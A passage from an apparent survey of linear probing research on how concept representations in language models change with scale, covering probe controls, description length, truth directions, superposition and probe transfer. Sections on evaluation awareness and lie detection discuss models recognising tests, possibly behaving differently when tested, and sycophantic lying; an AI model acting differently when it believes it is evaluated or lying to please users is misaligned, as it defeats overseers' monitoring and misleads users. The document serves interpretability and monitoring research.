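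Recent work has designed controls to test specific alternative explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to success when transplanted. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, but the experiment used only one model size from each family, so it can't show an effect of scale.

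### How many bits does it take?

Two probes can have the same final accuracy even if one needed far more examples or a far more complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference. They imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels, which is lower when the labels are easier to predict from the activations.

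In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, …, n. Nobody has a trained probe for the first block, so each of its labels costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Then both sides fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe fitted to all earlier blocks)

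where the sum runs over all labels after the first block.

Suppose we split 800 true/false labels into blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. With model A, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after training on the first 100 labels. With model B, the probability is 0.6 after 100 labels, 0.75 after 200 and 0.9 after 400. Both probes end up at 0.9, but encoding the labels takes 206 bits with model A and 318 with model B.

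Voita and Titov also use a version in which the sender transmits the probe's weights along with the labels, so a more complicated probe makes the message longer. They tried it on Hewitt and Liang's two tasks with ELMo's input vectors, which represent each word without its context. The probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but the random tags took 267 kilobits to transmit, compared with 163 for the real ones. Input vectors identify a word exactly, so a large enough probe can memorise each word's random tag, and the description length includes the bits needed to do so.

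Description length was also more stable than accuracy. With one random seed, the probe was slightly more accurate on layer 1 of ELMo than on layer 2, and with another seed the order was reversed. The description lengths always gave the same order. This stability matters when comparing models of different sizes, because the differences in accuracy are often small.

For those comparisons, the online version takes width into account without a separate control. A probe with 8,192 weights usually needs more examples than one with 4,096, unless the concept stands out clearly. If the larger model still has the shorter code, its activations make the concept easier to learn. Neither Gurnee and Tegmark nor Godey and colleagues report this measure, so it isn't known whether their larger models would have needed fewer labelled places.

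### More knowledge or a more linear format?

A non-linear probe can use information that no weighted sum can extract. If a larger model encoded the same information in a more linear form, the linear probe's score would rise toward the non-linear probe's score, which would stay the same. If the larger model encoded more information, both scores would rise.

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted both kinds of probe at the same relative depth in each Llama-2 model. Their non-linear probe was a network with 256 neurons. The table gives its R² minus that of the linear probe:

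| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| US places | 0.020 | −0.001 | 0.005 |
| New York City places | −0.015 | −0.007 | −0.047 |
| Historical figures | −0.010 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Songs, films and books | −0.042 | 0.002 | −0.001 |
| Headlines | −0.097 | 0.011 | −0.007 |

For world places, R² rises from 7B to 70B by 0.030 with the linear probe and 0.029 with the non-linear one, so the gap between them hardly changes. The larger model therefore has more information about where places are, and the linear probe captures about 98% of what the non-linear one does at every size. For US places, the linear score rises by 0.065 and the non-linear score by 0.050, so a more linear format could account for up to a quarter of the improvement. But the gap at 13B doesn't fit a steady trend, and differences this small may be noise.

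Where the numbers are negative, the non-linear probe did worse than the linear one, which is a weakness of the test. A network with 256 neurons can imitate a linear probe, so it should never do worse. But the network trained on the 7B model has more than a million weights and only 20,000 to 40,000 items in each dataset, and it evidently overfits. For the three lists of dates, the non-linear probe improves more with model size than the linear one, mainly because it did so badly on the 7B model. On those lists, the comparison can't show whether larger models contain more information or represent it more linearly. A different non-linear probe might also find information in the smaller model that this one missed.

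Acharya and colleagues leave the same issue unresolved for spelling. In their larger models, the last token of the question contained more linearly decodable information about a word than the word's own tokens did. The later layers may have computed something new, combined information from several tokens, or converted existing information into a format that suits linear probes. The researchers didn't fit non-linear probes, which might have helped distinguish these explanations.

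### The training text

Pythia-6.9B has almost the same number of parameters as Llama-2-7B and the same hidden width, so width can't explain its much lower scores for places and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the cause is that Pythia was trained on less text, but they didn't test this, and the two families also differ in the content of their training text and in their tokenizers.

The Llama-2 models were all trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the 70B model did better than the 7B model despite seeing only about 29 tokens per parameter, compared with 286. This is good evidence for an effect of size, but it doesn't separate the effect of parameter count from that of computation, because training a model with ten times the parameters on the same text takes about ten times the computation. Comparing checkpoints from a single model's training would show how much of the improvement more text can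 produce at a fixed width and depth. Pythia's developers published such checkpoints.

Later stages of training can matter more than size. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to judge whether a conversation was a test or real use. A tenfold increase in parameters raised AUROC by about 0.07, while instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within the same model family. These figures are for the models' own judgements, not for probes, but they are a reason not to mix base and instruction-tuned models when comparing sizes.

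### Which layer to read

Comparing models at a fixed relative depth is fair only if models of different sizes represent the concept at about the same relative depth. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that they don't for evaluation awareness. For each layer of 11 models, Manek took the difference between the average activations for test prompts and for real use, and measured how well this direction separated the two kinds of prompt in a set of 400 others. The table also gives the accuracy of each model's own answers when asked which prompts were tests. Guessing gives 0.5 in the last two columns.

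| Model | Best layer, as a share of depth | Probe's AUROC at that layer | Accuracy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.33 | 0.711 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.96 | 0.791 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.97 | 0.792 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.56 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.02 | 0.754 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.03 | 0.730 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.89 | 0.756 | 0.770 |
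| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.98 | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.30 | 0.586 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.38 | 0.873 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.43 | 0.694 | 0.515 |

In Qwen 2.5, the best layer to probe moves from the end of the network at 3B to the very beginning at 14B. It also moves earlier in the largest Gemma 2 model, but in Llama 3.2 it stays near the middle. Probing all of these models at 60% depth would therefore be close to the best layer in some and far from it in others. Even at the best layer, larger models don't score higher. Gemma 2's scores fall steadily as model size increases, and Qwen 2.5's peak at 3B.

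Manek cautiously suggests that larger models represent the difference between tests and real use more abstractly, which makes it available in earlier layers. A simpler possibility is that the probe just picked up differences in vocabulary between the two sets of prompts. The 14B Qwen model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.02 means the first one, and Manek read the activations as they entered each layer. Activations that early contain little more than the separate tokens, so averaging them over a prompt gives something close to a count of each word. If the probe relied on vocabulary, the best layer moved because the later layers became less useful to the probe, not because the model recognised tests earlier.

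Choosing the best layer after seeing the test scores creates a different problem, because the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate. Larger models have more layers, so their best scores tend to be more inflated. If every layer had the same true score and independent, normally distributed errors, the best score among Llama-2-7B's 32 layers would be about 2.1 standard deviations too high on average, and the best among Llama-2-70B's 80 layers about 2.4. With a standard deviation of 0.01, this would inflate the larger model's score by about 0.004 more than the smaller model's. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real difference should be smaller.

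Acharya and colleagues probed 12 evenly spaced layers in every model and chose the layer for each part of the test data by its accuracy on the other parts. Taking the best layer instead raised the scores by only 0.001 to 0.019, and the increase was no larger in deeper models. Picking the best layer therefore inflates scores slightly but doesn't explain why larger models did better in their study.

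### Information a model has no use for

If the larger model still does better with all these controls in place, it contains more decodable information, but it may not use that information. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still read the tense of new sentences from these networks about as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. For the simplest network, which adds up the vectors of a sentence's words, probe accuracy was 82.2% after past-tense training and 82.4% after mixed-tense training, compared with 50% for guessing.

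Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text, and the networks' own training did not penalize keeping it. When the same kind of network started from random vectors, the accuracy for tense fell from 84% to 60%.

A large language model must continue all kinds of text, so its activations probably contain a lot of information that is irrelevant to any one answer. A larger model has more room for it.

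The last column of Manek's table gives a reason not to treat the probe's score as a measure of behaviour. The 1.5B and 3B Qwen models have the best probe scores in their family but answer no better than chance. Llama 3.2 1B has the best probe score of all and is also near chance, although it gave a usable answer for only 60% of the prompts. Answers to direct questions are also an incomplete measure of whether a model uses what the probe detects, since a model could recognise a test and behave differently without being able to report it.

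Erasing a single direction, as with the Oslo sentence, may not be enough to test for use, because the same information can remain along other directions. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore repeats the erasure. The researchers first remove the direction of a probe with weights w from every activation:

x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w

Then they fit a new probe to what is left, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than chance. If this makes the model's predictions much worse than removing the same number of random directions does, the model was probably using the information.

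A comparison of model sizes should allow the number of directions removed to vary, because a wider model may spread the same concept over more directions. Marks and Tegmark's interventions on truth directions come closest to such a comparison, but they shifted activations instead of erasing information and covered only two sizes.

### A fair comparison across sizes

The best starting point is one family of base models in four or more sizes, all trained on the same text in the same order. Several training runs at each size would be better, because a difference between two single models can be due to chance. Researchers should use the same examples for every model and test the probes on words, cities or topics that are absent from the probes' training data. They should also probe the same number of evenly spaced layers in each model and choose among those layers using data separate from the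 test set.

At each model size, researchers would then fit a linear probe to the full activations, another to a fixed number of components, and a non-linear probe tuned to avoid overfitting. They would repeat the linear probe on random labels, on an untrained copy of the model, and on simple features of the text. If the improvement disappears when the number of components is fixed, and also appears in the untrained copies, width is the likely cause. If only the linear probe improves, the format of the information has changed. If the linear and non-linear probes improve by the same amount, the larger model has more information. Erasing the concept at every size would show whether larger models' answers also depend on it more.

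A gap between two accuracies can shrink because one of them has little room left to improve. Acharya and colleagues found that the gap between the probe's accuracy on a word's last letter and the model's own accuracy shrank from 0.42 in the smallest models to 0.01 in the largest. But the probe was almost perfect on the largest models, so they compared the accuracies p on the scale log(p / (1 − p)), where going from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as much as going from 0.50 to 0.67. On this scale the trend was no longer statistically significant, and they dropped the claim, as they had committed to do before running the analysis.

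Their study meets more of these requirements than the earlier studies of places and truth. They test on new words, subtract what simple properties of the word can predict, choose layers on separate data, and find about the same growth within model families as across them. They don't use random labels, non-linear probes or interventions, and their largest model has 14 billion parameters.

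## Why do models encode concepts linearly, and should size strengthen it?

A language model is trained only to predict text, so it could store information about truth or latitude in a form that no linear probe can extract. Researchers have proposed several reasons why linear probes can often extract it anyway. Some imply that larger models should have cleaner linear structure, while others imply only that larger models should store more information.

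### Why tracking truth helps with prediction

A text that calls the moon landing a hoax may well also claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first falsehood can better predict the second. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) use the term "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" for the idea that true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. They built a one-layer transformer to test whether this co-occurrence is enough to produce a truth direction.

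Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weak. In 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled 2.1% of events as certainly false. Pairs of events from the same article both had this label 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. But in this kind of labelling, "certainly false" means that the event did not happen according to the article. The resignation in "The minister did not resign" would get this label even if the sentence is true. The figures therefore show clustering of denials rather than of false statements.

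The toy model's training examples consist of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random, so the first pair shows whether the second is likely to be reliable. If there are many possible attributes, a model that uses this clue lowers its average loss on the last token by

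H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is a full bit if half the examples are true, and about 0.08 bits if 99% are, as in the main experiments.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a single attention layer can detect truth when every token has its own coordinate. For the subject "France", the layer adds the expected answer, Paris, and subtracts France. For the attribute "Paris", it adds France and subtracts Paris. These terms cancel for the true pair "France, Paris". For the false pair "France, Rome", four terms remain: plus Paris, minus France, plus Italy and minus Rome.

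A linear probe can't yet separate the two cases because, as with the invented sentences containing "not", the activations for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" have the same sum as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales every activation to the same length, makes them separable. Suppose the activation also contains a 1 for the current token and a 1 for its position, and each leftover term has size 1. The squared length is then 2 after a true pair and 6 after a false one. Dividing by the length turns the position's 1 into 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 after a true pair and 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 after a false one, so a probe can separate true pairs from false ones using that number alone. The same rescaling makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true pair, which lowers the loss.

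The researchers then trained every part of such a model, with 512 subjects and a width of 256. It learned in two phases. Within 1,000 batches it had memorised the facts, and it predicted the memorised attribute with near certainty even after a false pair. Truth abruptly became linearly decodable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after false pairs. A higher share of true examples delayed the second phase, which did not occur without false examples.

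The toy model suggests that a model needs a minimum size to encode truth linearly, but that the encoding doesn't steadily improve with further size. When Ravfogel and colleagues varied the width and the number of facts, truth was linearly decodable in every combination except those with a width of 32. A larger model could still benefit from memorising more facts, because a model can only detect a mismatch with a fact it has learned. But for a fact as familiar as "Paris is in France", this account gives little reason to expect a cleaner truth direction at 70 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

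In the toy data, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with its subject, so a misconception that most texts repeat would count as true.

### Evidence from Llama and Pythia

Small transformers with 2 to 9 layers showed the same two phases on pairs of ordinary English sentences that were either both true or both false. The researchers then tested Llama-3-8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. The model gave the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after false sentences than after true ones. This fits the hypothesis, although a model may also continue any pattern in its prompt, including wrong answers. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements to one layer's activations tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

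The most useful check for the question of size uses a single model at different points in its training. Ravfogel and colleagues gave checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B groups of statements with a true or false context. They measured how often the model completed the last fact correctly, how well a linear probe classified the context, and how much a false context raised the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty:

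| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe's AUROC | Rise in entropy after false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 | 0.286 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

As the model trains, the probe improves from chance to an AUROC of 0.83, while the model's width and depth stay the same. Training alone can therefore produce the kind of improvement that studies comparing models of different sizes attribute to scale. The numbers are noisy, since the AUROC was 0.38 before training, when it should have been about 0.5.

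Pythia differs from the toy model in two ways. Its probe improves while the model is still learning facts, perhaps because real training keeps introducing new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that layer normalisation creates Pythia's truth signal, which builds up gradually over many layers. So real models may well have the same incentive to track truth as the toy model, but they probably don't compute it the same way.

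### Truth as a trait of the author

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an older explanation. It suggests that models group similar authors into personas. Reliable sources share features such as a formal style, so a model can infer from a text's style that its claims are probably true. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a truth direction can also arise without such clues, by removing all of them from their toy data. A model trained on real text could develop one either way.

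Joshi and colleagues tested their idea with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. A linear probe on the question alone predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score of about 65%. The model had not yet answered, so the probe must have relied on something about the question, such as its style or a false assumption in it.

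Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions. According to an automatic judge, its share of truthful answers to the remaining, unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't help. The model seems to have switched to a generally truthful persona, but they concede that "no" is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

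To control how truthful the writers of the training text were, the researchers trained small transformers on equations from invented agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, so the same operation on 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. In one version, some agents were truthful about nearly every operator and others about almost none. In the other, each agent was truthful about different operators. Probes predicted the model's truthfulness on new operators better in the first version. On this account, a model learns a general truth direction only if writers who are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on others.

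The models retained information about the answer they didn't give. For an operator that some agents had never used in training, probes could decode both the true and the false result just before the model answered, whichever kind of agent the equation came from.

Joshi and colleagues didn't compare model sizes. A larger model is presumably better at distinguishing kinds of author, so its persona features might separate more sharply. But a probe could then score higher by detecting the style of reliable writing, without getting better at detecting truth. The model's answers wouldn't have to become more truthful either. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models answered TruthfulQA less truthfully, and later work in which the trend reversed beyond a certain size.

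### From next-word odds to directions

Both of these accounts explain why a model would track truth, but they don't explain why so many other concepts are linear too. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, look for the reason in how models turn activations into words. A model gives each possible next word y a fixed vector g(y) and multiplies it by the final activation f(x) for the text x. The odds between two words then depend on the difference of their vectors:

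ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen))

The same holds for "man" and "woman". If the odds of male to female are the same for royalty as for everyone else in every text x that leaves gender open, then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with f(x) for every such text. The two differences are therefore equal, except possibly in components orthogonal to f(x) for all these texts, and their shared part is a direction for gender.

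Real odds rarely fit this pattern exactly, so Jiang and colleagues add a second argument. If the text has already established that the ruler is a woman, "king" should get a probability close to zero, which requires the model to make the product of the activation and the word difference very large. This is like fitting a logistic regression to separable data, where training settles on the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. In a simplified version of the problem, they prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, turns the differences for all the word pairs towards the same direction.

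In simulations with three to seven yes/no concepts, the word differences for a concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The directions aligned rapidly as the loss fell, and they remained reasonably linear when the model had fewer dimensions than concepts. In Llama-2-7B, the difference between French and Spanish versions of a sentence pointed more towards the difference between French and Spanish words than towards most other word differences, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations.

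The theory contains no term for model size. It might indirectly imply more linear structure in larger models, since they reach a lower loss. However, it concerns the final activation and concepts that distinguish one next word from another, whereas truth probes usually work best in the middle layers, and whether a sentence is true rarely determines the next word by itself.

For dates and places, the wave account of Karkada and colleagues gives a more definite prediction. Simple word vectors with d numbers learn the d strongest patterns in how words occur together. For a cycle such as the months, the squared strength of the wave that repeats n times is proportional to

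1 / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ measures how far apart two dates can be and still occur together often. Once waves are fast, doubling their frequency cuts this to about a quarter. Narrow vectors therefore keep the slow waves and lose the fast ones, which a probe needs for fine distinctions. A wider model should have room for more of them and should let a probe date things more precisely.

Karkada and colleagues confirmed part of this in word vectors that represent years. The probe's error fell as they included more components, but its test error rose sharply when the number of components approached the number of training examples. They did not vary the size of a language model. Their theory is consistent with probes predicting dates more accurately from larger Llama-2 models, but so is the simpler explanation that larger models have learned more facts.

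### More features than dimensions

Superposition means storing more features than an activation has dimensions. In three dimensions, only three directions can be exactly perpendicular, but many more can be nearly so, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, from which researchers extracted millions of features, although its activations have orders of magnitude fewer dimensions.

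Superposition causes interference between features that overlap. Random directions of length 1 in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the typical overlap is the square root of that. Doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192, as between the smallest and largest Llama-2, lowers the typical overlap from 0.016 to 0.011. If 100 other features of strength 1 are also active, the interference in a simple measurement of one feature falls from about 0.16 to 0.11.

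This is the most direct argument for cleaner structure in larger models. It would also explain why logistic regression found more effective truth directions in Llama-2-70B than in the 13B model. But it holds only if the number of active features grows more slowly than the width. If both double, the interference stays at 0.16.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how width affects loss in a small network that compresses a long list of features into m numbers and then reconstructs the list. When the network stored only the most frequent features, its loss depended on how common the ignored ones were. When it stored all of them with overlaps, its loss fell roughly as 1/m. They also report that four families of open language models follow nearly the same rule, with loss falling as 1/width^0.91 (±0.04 in the exponent).

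Liu and colleagues made this comparison by treating each token as a feature and measuring the overlaps in the part of the model that converts activations into words. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that these measurements do not establish why loss falls with size in the rest of the network. Nobody seems to have measured the corresponding overlaps for truth, places or dates, for example by tracking how much a truth direction overlaps with other features across several sizes of one model family.

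Even the smallest models discussed here should have room for a truth direction. Garg and colleagues prove that a layer can store exponentially many features in a form that linear probes can read. They add that a next layer with d neurons can apply only d such probes, which suggests that layers do more than extract features one at a time.

### Days on a circle

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reports circular representations of the weekdays and of the months in many but not all layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

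Linear probes can still read some information from a circle, such as whether a day is Monday. If Monday lies at angle 0, the weighted sum that measures how far a point lies in Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, so a cut-off at 0.8 picks out Monday. But no weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates can number the days from 1 to 7 in order, because Sunday is next to Monday. In the wave account, circles and readable timelines have the same origin, since the slowest pair of waves for a repeating concept traces a circle.

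Engels and colleagues had reported that phrases for early and late times of day shifted a weekday's activation towards its neighbours, suggesting that the arc between Monday and Tuesday might represent Monday evening. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and moved an activation along it in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly in between, as if there were seven separate states.

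The arcs did not contain the time of day either. When Gupta and colleagues combined clock times with weekdays, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. Within the plane, adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3°, and adding "very rainy" moved it about as far. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train, while an equally long push outside the plane changed the prediction by one or two hours. The activations formed seven clusters in ordinary web text too.

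The model therefore doesn't use the curve that the researchers drew between the clusters. The same may be true of other smooth shapes that researchers have fitted through activations, including those for years. None of these studies shows whether larger models have more or fewer circles. Gupta and colleagues examined three models, but they differ in much more than size.

### Small pushes in GPT-2

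*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (Nettasinghe and Joseph, 2026) does claim that internal structure becomes more linear with size, but in a different sense. It examines how a small push changes as it passes through the layers. For ten classification tasks, such as detecting toxic comments or positive reviews, Nettasinghe and Joseph computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer. They then approximated each layer's response to small changes by a linear map with only 32 dimensions, and chained these maps to predict how strongly a push at any given layer would shift the concept at the end.

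They compared these predictions with the effects of real pushes in three sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects across the layers was 0.77 in the smallest model, 0.81 in the medium one and 0.995 in the large one. Spreading the pushes across layers according to the approximation also achieved the same shift with less total force than pushing equally at every layer.

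Any smooth function is nearly linear for small enough changes, so the surprise is that 32 dimensions are enough and that they capture more in the larger model. But the approximation holds only around a particular prompt, with the activations of all earlier tokens frozen, so it doesn't describe how the model processes text in general. The trend also varies across tasks, since some were already highly predictable in the smaller models.

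The measure might favour deeper models. The three models have 12, 24 and 36 layers, and a smooth curve can more easily produce a high correlation across 36 points than across 12. This can't be the whole explanation, because the medium model has twice as many layers as the smallest and scores only slightly better. Still, nearly all of the improvement comes between the medium and largest models, which both have fewer than a billion parameters. Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest greater width and better-formed concept directions as possible causes, but they don't test either. Repeating the experiment on the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text, would cover a much wider range of sizes.

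## Do truth probes survive a change of topic, context or role?

Most of the truth probes described so far classified short statements with no preceding text. Monitoring an AI assistant requires a probe that also works when the assistant is solving an equation, is forty messages into a conversation about mysticism, or is playing a character at a user's request. A probe that scores well on a larger model is useful in these situations only if its direction still separates true statements from false ones.

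### Mistakes in ten different tasks

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether one probe can detect a model's mistakes in any task. They had two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, with tasks including trivia, mathematics and judging film reviews. They then marked the answers right or wrong and fitted linear probes to predict the marks. The models are all about the same size, so the study can't show an effect of scale.

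The probes worked best on the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, probing the last answer token gave an AUROC of 0.85 for trivia and 0.92 for mathematics, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the last token of the whole response.

Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset usually beat chance on the others, but their test was generous because it also counted probes that ranked the answers in reverse as successes. The transferred probes rarely beat a method that needs no training, which takes the lowest raw score the model gave any token of its answer. The exceptions were transfers between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall or two kinds of common-sense reasoning. The researchers concluded that models have several skill-specific notions of truth.

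The data don't fully support that conclusion. These probes predict whether the model's answer is correct, and the signs of a mistake may differ between tasks even if the model represents truth the same way in all of them. A probe for trivia could do well by detecting whether the model recognises the person in the question, but that wouldn't help predict mistakes about a film review.

The choice of layer may also have made probes seem to transfer less well than they can. Orgad and colleagues used the layer that worked best within each test dataset, but *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* shows that a near-perfect score on familiar data doesn't identify the layer where a probe transfers best. In that study, probes for simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4 but ranked false negated statements above true ones until about layer 10.

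How well probes transfer between datasets also differs between model families. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes for correct answers in a Llama model beat a constant guess by 18.9 percentage points on their own datasets and by 15.2 on others. In a Gemma and a Qwen model, probes applied to other datasets did worse on average than the constant guess.

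### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that a model can have both general and specific truth directions. Some directions would separate true from false statements of every kind, some would work for several kinds, and others for only one. A probe trained on one kind finds a mixture of these directions, so its failure on other kinds doesn't prove that the model lacks a general direction.

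They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with true and false statements of five kinds:

| Kind | Example of a true or honest statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | Telling the jury the correct information is not wrong |

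Ying and colleagues added two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they asked the model science questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases, which they counted as lies. In the honest cases used for comparison, the expert favoured the model's original answer. For lies under inverted expectations, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and followed this with a true or false statement. They labelled the true statements as lies because they break the instruction.

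Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best specialised probe.

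Part of the failure comes from the labels. Because the true inverted statements are labelled as lies, a probe for literal truth should score close to 0 on the inverted statements. A probe for obedience should score close to 1. A score of 0.55 suggests a mixture. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on the inverted statements and tested it on the five kinds of truth, it scored 0.28. It had evidently learned to rank false statements above true ones, so the activations still reflected literal truth while the model was supposed to be dishonest.

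For the same reason, the jointly trained probe can't be measuring literal truth. It has to give true statements a high score after a request for a fact and a low score after the request for dishonesty, and the statements it scores high are all ones the user asked for.

The sycophantic answers may not be lies either, if the model treated the expert's opinion as evidence. That would fit the finding that it changed its answer less often when it had been confident of its first one. In that case, a truth probe should classify the new answer as true.

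Training the model to be an assistant made this transfer worse. Probes trained on factual kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models. In the assistant versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Size made little difference, although the two models come from different releases. Qwen models showed the same effect of assistant training, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

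### What it means for two probes to agree

Earlier studies had often compared truth probes by the angle between their weights, and took a large angle as evidence of separate representations. Ying and colleagues show that this can mislead. They propose a measure that takes into account how much the activations vary in each direction:

cos_Σ(a, b) = a·Σb / √((a·Σa)(b·Σb))

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the first number in the activations has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. Probes with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.6, but the new measure gives 0.999 because the second number hardly varies and so adds little to the variation in either probe's output.

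Across pairs of datasets, this measure predicted how well a probe would transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so if one probe classifies that data almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must do well too. It therefore doesn't explain why probes transfer. The result does weaken the case for concluding that two probes capture separate notions of truth because their weights are perpendicular.

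### Erasing one kind of truth

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions separately, using repeated erasure, as in amnesic probing. They first applied it to all the datasets together until they had five directions. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of statements correctly, depending on the dataset. They then removed directions shared by only some of the datasets. Probes fitted to what was left worked well on their own kind of truth but were close to chance on the others.

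In another test, they erased everything a linear probe could use to recognise one kind of truth, then retrained the probes for the other kinds. The retrained probes still performed perfectly on their own data but did no better than chance on the erased kind. They transferred to some of the remaining kinds but not others, as one would expect if the kinds share only some directions.

The "general" directions may still be combinations of specific ones, as Ying and colleagues mention. Suppose a model represents definitional truth along one direction and empirical truth along another, perpendicular to the first. A probe that adds the two directions classifies both kinds correctly, although the model has no feature for truth in general. Transfer between the five kinds is therefore stronger evidence for a shared signal, because the probe was trained without examples of the kind it was tested on.

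They also added the directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Most of the specific directions raised the probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, by about 5% on average, and the general direction lowered it by about 7% on average. These effects are too small to settle which directions the model relies on.

### What context does to the direction

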